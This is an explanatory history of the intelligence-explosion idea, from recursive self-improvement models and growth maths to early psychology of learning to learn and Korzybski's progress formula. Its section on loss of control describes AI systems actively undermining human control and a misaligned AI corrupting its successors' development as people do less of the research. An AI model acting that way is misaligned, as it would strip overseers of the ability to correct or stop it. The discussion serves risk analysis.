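# The intelligence explosion and learning to learn: a history of the idea, from early twentieth-century psychology to superintelligence

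## The claim and the steps it depends on

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that some researchers expect once machines design better machines. They reason that a mind or machine that improves how it learns will then learn faster. If it uses that faster learning to improve how it learns again, the next improvement will come sooner or be larger, and so on with each round. After enough rounds, machines would be far more intelligent than humans, and people might be unable to correct or stop them.

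The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term *intelligence explosion* in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. The usual word today is *superintelligence*, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains.

The claim depends on five steps:

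1. A learner can improve its own way of learning.
2. The improved learner is also better at making further improvements.
3. The gains do not shrink too fast from one round to the next.
4. Machines can run the whole loop with little human help.
5. People then lose control of the machines.

One step can be true even if the next is false. For example, many students learn better study habits, but few keep finding better ones at an ever faster rate. The steps also have different origins. Psychologists studied how learning improves, social theorists wrote about accelerating progress, and fiction writers imagined machines that design machines. The full five-step argument appears only after the Second World War.

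### Improving the skill, the learning and the improver

Someone who learns Spanish by copying out word lists knows more Spanish every week, but their method of learning stays the same. If they discover that reviewing words at growing intervals doubles the number they remember, their learning improves once, and they then progress at a steady but higher rate. If they find a better method every few months, their learning improves repeatedly. Improving the improver would mean getting better at finding methods, so that each discovery shortens the search for the next.

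*Learning to learn* means getting faster or better at learning new tasks because of earlier learning. It is related to *transfer*, in which practice on one task affects performance or learning in another. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs acquire abilities from data, *meta-learning* covers methods by which a program improves its own learning procedure.

In *From Grind to Grasp*, Peter Sunehag (2026) of Google DeepMind puts these ideas in terms of work. He observes that a chess novice may need long calculation to understand a position that an expert grasps almost at once, because experience has reduced the work required. The same measure applies to building a better AI system. Sunehag uses the term "recursive gain" for when a system helps build a successor that is more efficient at making further improvements. The successor needs less work to make the next advance of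 similar size, or gets further with the same resources. Such gains count as recursive self-improvement only if they continue across a sequence of systems.

This is a stricter test than measuring how quickly advances arrive, because a field can speed up when more people and computers join it, even while each advance takes more work than the last.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a related scale with three levels. At the lowest level, a program alters its own code without necessarily performing better, as some computer viruses do. At the middle level, it improves its performance within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. It improves its ability to improve only at the highest level. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) places virtually all of today's language models and agents at the middle level.

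### Four learners over ten rounds

A small calculation shows how much these differences matter. Four learners each gain 10 units of skill in the first round. Learner A continues to gain 10 units a round. B doubles its rate once, after round one. C raises its rate by 50% every round. D raises its rate by 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%, and continues halving the percentage each round.

| Learner | Total after 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Gain in round 10 |
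|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: constant rate | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| B: rate doubles once | 30 | 50 | 90 | 190 | 20 |
| C: rate rises 50% every round | 25 | 47.5 | 132 | 1,133 | 384 |
| D: rises in rate keep halving | 25 | 44 | 87 | 205 | 24 |

B, C and D all learn to learn, but only C grows exponentially. D improves its learning nine times but finishes only slightly ahead of B, which improves its learning once. D's rate can never exceed about 23.8 units a round, so its gains in later rounds are almost as uniform as A's. Ten more rounds would bring D to about 443 units and C to about 66,500.

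The first few rounds are a poor guide to later ones. C and D have identical records after two rounds, and after three rounds B is ahead of both. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the general point about AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he argues that an observer cannot tell from the returns over a finite period whether a process will explode.

The totals don't show where C's extra 50% comes from. C may be using its better learning to find each new method, in which case it is improving the improver. But the totals would be the same if a teacher gave C a better method every round, and then there would be no loop.

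To tell these cases apart, researchers need to compare an old and a new improver that start from the same place with the same resources. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, uses "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes to a system. It describes such a comparison for a system named MetaRSI-v1. In the second term of the test, the updated improver raised performance by 7.2 points, and the improver without the update raised it by 4.9. After five terms, their total gains were 26.2 and 20.7 points, respectively.

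That is evidence for the step from better learning to better improving, though only in one setting and with the resources used for the update counted separately. The gains also shrank from term to term with either improver, which is closer to D's pattern than to C's. A similar test of another system, AIDE², was inconclusive. A research agent that the system had discovered ended at a score of about 0.780, and the original improver ended at about 0.782.

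### How fast the gains may shrink

*Exponential growth* is growth by a constant percentage in each equal period, so the doubling time stays fixed. Money at a fixed rate of interest grows this way, and so does C's rate of learning, which doubles about every 1.7 rounds. In *faster-than-exponential growth*, the percentage keeps rising and doubling times shrink. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Doubling takes about seven months at a steady 10% a month and less than three at 30%. *Levelling-off growth* slows as the quantity nears a ceiling, as D's rate of learning does.

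D reaches a ceiling because its percentage rises shrink so quickly. Shrinking rises do not always produce a ceiling. If the rises had been 50%, 25%, 16.7%, 12.5% and so on (50% divided by one, two, three, four), D's rate would eventually have passed any given level, though it would have grown more slowly than an exponential.

One process can go through several kinds of growth in turn. Ord thinks it plausible that AI capability would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research, then faster than exponentially while machines take over the work and each round gets shorter. It would then grow exponentially again, at machine speed, until it nears some limit and flattens out. That limit might be the best intelligence that physics allows, or a much lower one set by a shortage of training data or a weakness in the initial design.

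Some mathematical models of the fastest phase contain a *finite-time singularity*, a definite date at which a quantity becomes infinite. For example, if every doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would take only twice as long as the first. Few if any researchers expect a real machine to reach a singularity. Ord shows that a process made of separate rounds of improvement can reach one only if the *generation time*, the time from one AI system to its successor, shrinks towards zero quickly enough, and considers that highly unlikely. Growth can be faster than exponential even if the generation time stays the same, since each round can bring a larger percentage gain than the last.

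Two numbers recur in the technical debate. The first is the *growth exponent*, p, which measures how strongly the speed of improvement depends on current capability. In the simple growth equation, speed is proportional to capability raised to the power p. When p is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed.

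The *returns to research*, r, is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. More efficient software lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain that once AI does all the research, progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. If r is exactly 1, the pace holds steady. If r is below 1, progress slows because discoveries get harder faster than the AI workforce grows.

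Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, but this depends on whether self-improvement passes the threshold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the loop.

People disagree over whether an intelligence explosion is likely partly because they define the term differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, mean an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition, in which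 effort spent on improving cognition makes further effort of that kind yield returns at an accelerating rate. Someone can therefore expect years of progress in a few months and still think it absurd that capabilities would become infinite.

### How much of the loop machines run

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which an AI system helps to make a more capable system, which then does the same. People may still take part. The word "self" can mislead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that no single program has to rewrite its own code, and that the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure, provided that each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process refers back to itself.

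Writers define the term differently. Ord includes cases in which humans still do almost all of the work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet," the company wrote in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, which lists research judgment among the things people still supplied: choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

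The human share of the work matters because it can set a minimum generation time. If a round of improvement takes ten weeks, and people need one of those weeks to set goals and check results, machines that did everything else instantly would cut the round to one week. No further improvement in the machines could shorten it. Some delays would remain even without people. Chan and colleagues point to limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more.

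A loop that machines run entirely might still slow down. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several ideas that discussions of recursive self-improvement tend to merge. Feedback loops are common in technology; better computer chips, for example, run the software that designs the next chips. AI research becomes *automatable* when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, even if companies go on employing the humans. *Self-sustaining acceleration* is a stronger condition, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Automatable research meets that condition only if the gains persist from round to round, so showing that machines can run the loop does not settle whether the gains will shrink.

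### From capable machines to loss of control

*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems that shape their future. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it in pursuit of their own goals.

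The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that Yoshua Bengio chaired, lists three conditions for the severe scenarios in which AI systems actively undermine human control. The systems must have the capability to undermine control, they must tend to use it, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. An intelligence explosion would meet the first condition but not necessarily the other two. Experts disagree widely about the overall risk, according to the report. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

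Chan and colleagues argue that the loop could lead to a loss of control because, as people do less of the research, they lose both the opportunities and the expertise to notice and fix problems. A *misaligned* AI system, one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended, could then corrupt the development of its successors. Faster progress leaves less time to find the fault before the next system arrives. People could also lose control without an explosion. For instance, the *Singapore Consensus* notes that they could deliberately release highly autonomous AI systems.

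## Psychologists on learning to learn, 1901 to 1949

Decades before anyone tried to build machines that improve their own way of learning, psychologists studied whether people and animals could do so. Their experiments showed that both can learn to learn, but the improvement was mostly limited to similar tasks and levelled off with practice.

The later argument for an intelligence explosion combines two ideas from this period, that intelligence is a single general quantity and that teaching can raise it. If both are true, a mind could in principle increase the ability it uses to learn everything else. But the psychologist who argued that teaching raises intelligence did not think intelligence was a single thing.

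### General intelligence and whether teaching can raise it

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, set out to measure how strong this tendency is. He tested how finely children could tell apart sounds, lights and weights, and compared the results with three people's ratings of their intelligence. He used *correlation*, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Three senses and three sets of ratings gave nine correlations, of which the lowest was 0.25 and the average was 0.38.

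Spearman believed that the true relationship was stronger, because errors of measurement hide real connections. He corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by a figure for how well repeated measurements of the same thing agree:

true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(agreement for first measure × agreement for second measure)

If both measures have an agreement of about 0.64, the correction raises 0.38 to roughly 0.6. But Spearman had repeat measurements only for the ratings of common sense, and he assumed everything else was about equally reliable. A second method gave 0.54, and he adopted this lower figure to be safe.

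Spearman concluded that one general intellectual ability underlies performance on all such tests. Psychologists now call it *g*, and some critics reject the idea of placing intelligence on a single scale. Even if *g* exists, his correlations show only how people compare with one another at one time. Children who run fast may also tend to jump far, but that does not show that jumping practice would make them run faster.

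Alfred Binet, the French psychologist best known for his intelligence test, was more interested in whether intelligence can grow. He saw it as many small abilities working together, such as attention, memory and judgment, and he protested against the "brutal pessimism" of treating it as a fixed amount. His main evidence came from special classes for children about three years behind at school. He described the classes in a 1909 book known in English as *Modern Ideas About Children*.

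Many of these pupils could not listen, look carefully or sit still. Binet decided that useful facts could wait, and that "we first had to teach them how to learn". He and his colleagues devised exercises they called *mental orthopaedics*, by analogy with straightening a crooked spine. In one, the whole class froze at a signal, at first for a few seconds and later for a minute. In others, pupils carried full bowls of water between tables without spilling any, or made as many dots on paper as they could in ten seconds. They also looked at a board of objects for five seconds and then wrote down what they remembered.

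With training, two thirds of one class could name all nine objects on such a board. Members of the French parliament who visited and tried it did much worse. Binet explained that the pupils had trained intensively for this task and the politicians had not. He did not conclude that the pupils were more intelligent.

He had broader evidence too. After a year, the pupils made fewer mistakes in dictations of equal difficulty, read with more expression, and solved arithmetic problems they could not solve before. A school head who checked the classes every six months agreed that they had progressed. Binet asked readers to suppose that a whole class had started three years behind. After one year, he said, the pupils would be only two years behind, having covered two years of schoolwork in one. Scientific American's *What Alfred Binet and Maria Montessori Can Teach Us about Intelligence* repeats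 the figure as a result, but Binet offered it as a rounded illustration.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the exercises. The special classes had only about 15 pupils each, and the teachers gave easier lessons and checked that everyone had understood before moving on. Binet reported no comparison group with small classes but no exercises. He also admitted that separating the gain in intelligence from the gain in schooling would be extremely difficult. For practical purposes, he counted pupils as more intelligent if they had become better able to learn and absorb lessons.

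Binet thought such gains had a limit. He cited a typist who went from 300 words an hour to 1,100 after 56 daily sessions, and a study in which people cut the time they needed to cross out certain letters in a text from six minutes to three over 250 sessions. He wrote that progress in such experiments is usually large at first, then shrinks, and finally becomes practically zero. He believed that people can learn how to learn, but he thought the same law applied to intelligence as a whole.

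### Formal discipline and the experiments of 1901

Many teachers already believed that hard study strengthens the mind in general. On this view, which educators call *formal discipline*, practice in one subject improves memory, attention or reasoning in every other, so a pupil gains from learning Latin even if they never use it after leaving school.

The American psychologist William James doubted that training strengthens a general mental power. In 1890 he reported a memory experiment on himself and four friends, and the results confirmed his doubts, according to Roger Thomas (1999), in *"Learning to learn" in the 1940s*. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth (1901) tested the idea more thoroughly in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. They measured people on one task, trained them on another, and then measured them on the first again. If training strengthens a general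 power, performance should improve on both tasks.

In the first of their three articles, six people practised guessing the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres, learning the true area after each guess. Their guesses became more accurate, but nearly all of them improved less on other shapes than on rectangles. The exception was someone who had noticed their own habit of guessing too low and corrected for it whatever the shape, which is useful in almost any estimation task.

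Thorndike and Woodworth also found that skill could vary between areas of nearly equal size. In one series, the typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. With only ten guesses at each size, one such gap could be luck, but in four of the six series they examined, chance could not plausibly explain all the gaps.

The third article used tasks closer to schoolwork. Five people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after the training, they marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and every capital *A* on a sheet of 500 capitals. Neither the speed nor the accuracy they gained carried over fully to these other tasks. Accuracy improved most for the pairs *s* and *p*, and *e* and *r*, which each share a letter with the practised pair.

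Other trials followed one person at a time. Here are four of them, with times in seconds:

| Person and practice | Practised task | Unpractised task |
|---|---|---|
| T: 90 minutes marking verbs | Time 417 to 341, errors 10 to 1 | Other parts of speech: time 412 to 398, errors 15 to 4 |
| T: 188 minutes marking words with *a* and *n* | Time 583 to 436, errors 43 to 13 | Conjunctions and pronouns: time 136 to 149, errors 3 to 4 |
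| W: about 250 minutes marking English verbs | Time 617 to 431, errors 22 to 11 | Other parts of speech: time 2,556 to 2,455, errors 15 to 50 |
| W: 27 minutes marking words with two given letters | Time 261 to 134, errors 1 to 11 | Words with other letters: time 655 to 482, errors 12 to 28 |

After more than four hours of practice, W was 30% faster at marking verbs but only 4% faster at marking other parts of speech, with over three times as many errors. The last row shows a larger gain in speed on the unpractised task, but W may just have been rushing, since errors rose on both tasks.

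Small gains in speed can also come from taking a test twice. Eight other people took three of the tests twice with no training in between. Their times fell by 5%, 9% and 14%, but they missed more words the second time.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves performance on another only where the two share *identical elements*, such as the same letter, the same eye movements or the same habit of correcting an error. They described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations". In their view, people had many separate abilities to attend to particular things, rather than a general power of attention that training could strengthen.

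This is strong language for their evidence. The groups were small, and the test pages were not always equally difficult. Thorndike and Woodworth themselves called the experiments rough and warned readers not to take individual records too seriously. Other researchers later reported more transfer, especially in memory. Winch found that practice in memorising poetry helped people memorise history, and Sleight found that practice with tables helped with dates. The tasks in each pair had much in common, so the results fit a broad reading of identical elements, but they do not show transfer between very different tasks.

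Narrow transfer is a problem for the idea that practice can improve a general ability to learn. If people who spend four hours looking for verbs gain little at looking for adjectives, they are unlikely to have become better at learning chemistry, and even less likely to have become better at inventing methods of study. Gains in learning can compound only if they also make people better at improving how they learn. That could happen if the gains were general, which these experiments are evidence against, or if people directly practised improving how they learn.

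Thorndike and Woodworth also pointed out that their experiments had tested the effect of training on how well people performed the second task, "not on the ability to improve". Someone who has learned Latin might begin Russian no better than anyone else but then learn it faster. Testing people once before and once after training would miss this. To detect it, an experimenter has to compare whole learning curves across successive tasks.

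### Dewey's habit of learning

The American philosopher John Dewey used the phrase "learns to learn" in *Democracy and Education* (1916), where he compared a chick with a human baby. A chick can peck accurately at food within a few hours of hatching, while a baby needs about six months before it can judge whether an object is within reach and how to grasp it. But Dewey wrote that the chick's skill is like a railway ticket, good for one route only. The baby has to try many combinations of movements, and so develops methods that also work in other situations. Dewey thought it still more important that the human being "acquires a habit of learning. He learns to learn."

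Dewey saw in this "a possibility of continuing progress" and described a loop that sustains it. As social life becomes more complex, children need a longer childhood to prepare for it. This keeps them flexible for longer and lets them acquire more new abilities, which advances society further.

In the passage, as in the later argument, learning helps create the conditions for more learning. But Dewey's loop runs through families and societies over generations, and he did not claim that it speeds up. He gave no measurements, and he warned that habits can harden into ruts. No author is known to have argued before 1940 that learning to learn could lead to runaway intelligence. Dewey comes closest among these writers, but he was explaining why people can go on growing.

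### Bateson and the steepening curve

By the 1930s, many experimenters had noticed that their subjects got better at experimental tasks with practice. In a 1937 study by Ward, from which Thomas reproduces a graph, people memorised 16 lists of nonsense syllables one after another and tended to need fewer attempts for later lists. The syllables were new each time, so remembering the earlier lists could not help them. Robert Yerkes, who studied chimpanzees, reported less formally that after weeks or months of experiments the animals seemed to adapt to problems in general.

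The anthropologist Gregory Bateson turned this observation into a definition. He heard about it from the psychologist Lawrence Frank, who told him that animals become "test-wise" after a series of experiments. In 1942 Bateson wrote a commentary on a paper by his wife, Margaret Mead, and he later reprinted the commentary in his essay collection *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (Bateson, 1972). The commentary distinguishes two rates of improvement. *Proto-learning* is improvement within one task, and its rate is the slope of the learning curve. *Deutero-learning* is the change in that slope from one task to the next.

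Bateson illustrated this with an invented learner in three similar experiments. After ten trials, the learner gets 55% of the answers right in the first experiment, 70% in the second and 80% in the third. Proto-learning is the improvement within each experiment, and deutero-learning is the rise from 55 to 70 to 80 across the three. The experiments of 1901 lacked this comparison across tasks, which shows whether people learn the next task faster.

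The gains shrink even in this invented example, from 15 points to 10. They would have to shrink eventually, because nobody can score above 100%. To find out whether learning can keep accelerating, an experimenter would need tasks that grow harder or a measure with no upper limit.

Improvement also levelled off in real experiments. In 1940 the psychologist Clark Hull published curves for people who memorised successive series of syllables. Bateson reported that each person improved from session to session towards a limit, which differed from person to person. Hull put these curves in an appendix because his mathematical model described how people memorise a list and did not cover how they get better at memorising lists.

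In Bateson's definition, deutero-learning appears over a series of "similar" experiments, but he admitted that he could not say exactly what made two experiments similar. He suggested counting two tasks as similar if learning one speeds up learning the other. Jerome Bruner calls this rule the "transfer criterion" in *The psychology of learning* (2004). The rule is useful for sorting tasks, but it makes the claim that transfer occurs between similar tasks true by definition. To test that claim, researchers have to decide which tasks are similar before they see the results. Bateson expected experiments on deutero-learning to be "almost impossible", except in simple cases such as memorising syllables.

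Bateson thought that in learning to learn, people not only get faster but also pick up expectations about how the world works. Someone whose actions often bring rewards learns to look for things to do. If rewards come whatever the person does, as food followed a buzzer for Pavlov's dogs, they may become fatalistic and look only for signs of what is coming.

Such expectations can speed up learning on familiar kinds of problem but hinder it on others. An animal with long experience of the buzzer might never start the trial and error that a new problem requires. Bateson wrote that this kind of learning helps only if the animal "happens to be right" about the new situation.

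In a later essay in the same collection, Bateson renamed the two kinds of learning and extended them into a ladder:

- *Zero learning* is a fixed response that the creature does not correct.
- *Learning I* is a change in response through trial and error. For example, a rat learns that the food is on the left.
- *Learning II* is a change in how Learning I happens. After the experimenter has switched the food from side to side many times, the rat notices each switch more quickly.
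- *Learning III* is a change in how Learning II happens, so that the creature revises the way it forms such habits and expectations.
- *Learning IV* would be a change in Learning III. Bateson thought that it probably does not occur in any adult creature on Earth.

Learning III is the closest Bateson came to the idea of improving the improver. He offered no measurements of it, and he warned that demanding it of some people and animals can make them ill. He also did not claim that a creature moves through the levels faster as it rises. He thought that only evolution and individual development together reach the fourth level, because evolution changes the creatures that do the learning. In *Learning to learn*, Thomas calls the implications of Learning III "mind-boggling" but leaves open how to study it scientifically.

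### Harlow's monkeys

The American psychologist Harry Harlow showed that experiments on learning to learn were possible after all. He worked with rhesus monkeys at the University of Wisconsin and described the results in a 1948 lecture and a 1949 paper. Thomas notes that Bateson's hypothetical graphs closely anticipated Harlow's first two graphs of real data. But Harlow did not cite Bateson, and he submitted an early paper on the subject in June 1942, the year Bateson's commentary appeared. The two men seem to have reached the idea separately.

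Harlow tested monkeys with the Wisconsin General Test Apparatus, which kept the experimenter from giving them accidental hints. In each trial, a monkey saw two objects that differed in features such as colour, shape and size, and chose one of them. Only one had food under it. The same object hid the food throughout a problem, but it moved between left and right, so a monkey that always chose one side would do no better than chance. After a few trials, often six, the monkey got a new problem with a new pair of objects.

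The second trial is the most revealing. On the first trial with new objects, the monkey can only guess, but the result is all the information it needs. It should choose the same object again if it found food and switch to the other if it didn't. Harlow's student Marvin Levine later called this strategy "win-stay, lose-shift". A monkey that has learned this strategy chooses correctly on about half of first trials and on every trial after that.

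The series in Harlow's 1949 paper ran to 344 problems. On the first eight, the monkeys did little better than chance on the second trial, but on the last 56 their second choice was right well over 90% of the time. By then, one trial was usually enough for them to solve a problem with objects they had never seen before.

Harlow called this gain a *learning set*. His experiment addressed the difficulty about similar tasks, because he had designed the problems to a single pattern before it began. The objects changed with every problem, so the monkeys could not have carried over a preference for a particular colour or shape. They carried over a rule for using the result of the first trial, which identical elements in the narrowest sense do not explain.

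The rule would not help a monkey if the food changed places according to some hidden pattern, or if one trial did not give enough information. Harlow wrote that the most important learning for primates was "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters", which is a more modest claim than saying that every kind of learning ability improves. He also studied problems in which the rewarded choice switches. An infant monkey learned to turn left in a maze for food, and then the experimenter moved the food to the right. At first the monkey kept going left. After many such reversals, one failure was often enough to make it change.

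In the two-object problems, the task sets the ceiling, because even a far more intelligent animal could do no better than always being right from the second trial onwards. Harlow's results therefore cannot show whether a monkey that has mastered one family of problems would master each new family faster than the last. Hull's results are better evidence of a limit in the learner, because his subjects stopped improving at different levels of performance.

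The monkeys also had help from Harlow, who designed the problems, put them in order and supplied the food. They got better at learning as they worked through the series, but they did not improve the series itself.

Later work suggested that learning to learn is partly separate from ordinary learning. *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning* (Harlow, Harlow and colleagues, 1960) compared groups of monkeys between 60 and 360 days old. Their ability to solve a first two-object problem rose with age and levelled off at about 150 days. Their ability to form learning sets stayed below the adult level in every group, and the youngest monkeys had almost none. So an animal can be good at learning a single task and still learn little from it that helps with the next.

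### Warren's comparison of species

If learning to learn is a mark of intelligence, it might offer a way to compare species. The psychologist J. M. Warren suggested this in 1965 and published a graph, which Thomas describes, of results for six species. A rhesus monkey did best, with 85% of second trials correct after 400 problems. A rat and a squirrel came last, with 60% after 1,800 problems, only 10 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

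In 1970 another researcher, Hodos, extended the comparison to 16 species. A child with an IQ of 136 did best, choosing correctly on 100% of second trials after 100 problems. A tree shrew was still choosing correctly on only 50% after 1,000 problems. The results seemed to put animals on a single scale of learning ability, with humans at the top.

Warren gave up the comparison in 1974. Monkeys see colour, depth and fine detail better than most other mammals, and the problems required the animals to tell objects apart by sight. A rat might therefore do badly because it could hardly see the difference between two objects, rather than because it was poor at learning how to learn. Warren concluded that nobody could tell from the results how much of the gap came from eyesight and how much from learning.

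Rats do much better with smells. Warren cited a 1974 study by Slotnick and Katz in which rats chose between floral scents and seemed to follow the win-stay, lose-shift strategy. In 1998 Bailey and Thomas gave three rats 60 problems with scented ping-pong balls. In each problem, two balls smelled the same and a third smelled different, and the rats had to choose the different one. They were right on 87% of second trials in problems 16 to 30, and on 81% over problems 16 to 60.

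These rats never learned the general idea of an odd one out, since their first choices on new problems stayed at chance. They learned to use the result of the first trial, as Harlow's monkeys had. The tasks differ too much to rank the animals directly, but within 60 problems the rats reached about the same score on second trials as Warren's monkey had after 400.

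## The idea that knowledge grows exponentially, from Condorcet to Engelbart

The psychologists studied individual people and animals, whose gains tended to level off. A society can keep learning for longer because each generation can start with what earlier ones found out. Several writers argued that knowledge therefore grows faster the more of it there is. Growth is exponential if its rate is always proportional to the amount that already exists.

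### Condorcet and Adams

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described a loop of this kind in the 1790s in his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*. He wrote it while hiding from arrest during the French Revolution and died in prison in 1794, before it was published. He argued that progress in science improves education, which then leads to more progress in science. For example, an ordinary pupil leaving school in his day could know more mathematics than Isaac Newton had. Condorcet also hoped that education might eventually improve people's inborn mental abilities.

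According to *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis* (Prasad, 2019), Condorcet was the first person to model an intelligence explosion mathematically. The model starts from Condorcet's *jury theorem*. If people vote on whether a statement is true, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 11 voters will be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Prasad adds a loop in which better collective decisions improve schools and health, which leads to more voters who are each more likely to be right.

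This overstates the theorem. A probability cannot rise above 100%, so the gains must level off. Voting on a statement also does not produce new ideas to vote on. Condorcet described science and education improving each other, but the *Sketch* gives no growth rate. He planned to give proofs in a longer work but died before writing it.

The American historian Henry Adams tried to quantify the acceleration of progress in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, using coal power as his measure. He roughly estimated that the useful power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because engines came to draw three or four times as much power from each ton.

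Adams checked this rate against ocean steamers. A large one had 30,000 horsepower in 1905, and he halved that figure for each earlier decade to get 234 horsepower for 1835. He called this accurate enough for his purposes but gave no measured figure for 1835.

Adams was guessing about earlier centuries. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, which would make growth overall faster than exponential. He also proposed a rule that the force acting on the human mind squares every century. Starting from 2, this gives 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, so the doubling time halves every century. But Adams chose the rule because it was simple, and he admitted that "any other formula would do as well".

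Adams thought that the number of minds searching for new forces had grown from a few hundred at most in 1838 to many thousands in 1905. Some of the acceleration may therefore have come from having more researchers, even if none of them became better at research.

Adams doubted that people could keep up. He thought only one or two hundred people in the world could still follow the mathematics of the newest science. If the acceleration lasted another generation, he wrote, society would need a new kind of mind. The human mind had always responded so far, "but it would need to jump". He also considered that growth might stop, as a plant stops growing when it reaches its full size.

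### Korzybski's formula for progress

The Polish-born engineer Alfred Korzybski (1921), in *Manhood of Humanity*, gave a reason and a formula for exponential growth. He divided living things into three classes. Plants store the sun's energy, and animals can move through space. Humans can also build on the work of people who have died, an ability he called *time-binding*. A beaver builds the same kind of dam as its ancestors, but an engineer can start from what earlier engineers discovered.

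Korzybski illustrated this with an early human who spends fifty years discovering two truths about nature and making two or three simple objects. His son can learn this much faster and has time left to achieve something new. The inventor of the steam engine could not have built it alone in a world without iron. Korzybski estimated that the engine depended on about 6,000 years, or roughly 200 generations, of earlier work.

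These examples show that knowledge accumulates, but not that it grows exponentially. If the father discovers two truths, the son two more and the grandson another two, the family's total grows by two each generation, from 2 to 4 to 6. For exponential growth, inherited knowledge must also make people more productive, so that a generation that starts with twice as much discovers twice as much.

Korzybski believed that knowledge grows exponentially because "invention breeds invention." As his biographer Kodish explains in *Binding Time* (2014), he reasoned that if progress is cumulative, each generation's gain should be proportional to the knowledge already present. In 1920 Korzybski wrote out two series on a sheet of notepaper. One doubled from 2 to 1,024 in ten terms, and the other rose by equal steps from 2 to 20.

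In the published formula, the progress made by generation T is

PR^T

where P is a starting amount and R is the ratio between one generation's progress and the next. The total over T generations is

R ÷ (R − 1) × (PR^T − P)

With P = 1 and R = 2, ten generations go as follows:

| Generation | Progress in that generation | Total so far | Total if every generation added 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
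| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 62 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,046 | 20 |

When growth is proportional to the existing stock and R is 2, the tenth generation adds 1,024 units, about as many as the first nine generations combined (1,022).

Korzybski mistakenly wrote that the tenth generation's progress is 1,024 times that of the first. The correct figure is 512 times, because he defined the first generation's progress as PR, which is 2.

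### Problems with the formula

The formula needs a unit of progress, and Korzybski did not supply one. He borrowed from physics, where power is work divided by time, and treated a generation's progress as the work it does. Physicists can measure the work of lifting a stone, but there is no similar measure for discovering the law of gravity. Without a unit, nobody can say whether Newton's generation made twice as much progress as the one before it.

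Korzybski also had no evidence that R stays constant. He called 2 "a very small ratio", but over the 200 generations behind the steam engine, an R of 2 would multiply progress by about 10^60. An average R of only about 1.035 would make progress a thousand times faster over that period. Adams's doubling every ten years would give an R of 8 for a thirty-year generation. If both figures are even roughly right, R must have risen a great deal.

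Korzybski did say in a brief aside that P and R themselves increase, but he left the details for later. If R rises, growth is faster than exponential. R could also fall, because although a larger stock of knowledge gives people more tools and more ideas to combine, they may already have made the easiest discoveries. R would stay constant only if these two effects cancelled out, and nothing in the formula implies that they do.

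Another difficulty is that Korzybski did not treat slow progress as evidence against his law. He thought that science and technology were growing exponentially while ethics, law, economics and politics lagged behind, and that the widening gap led to wars and revolutions. He admitted that the law had never operated in every field, but wrote that it would once people understood that they were time-binders and made the social sciences properly scientific. His law is therefore partly a description of how knowledge grows and partly a recommendation about how it should.

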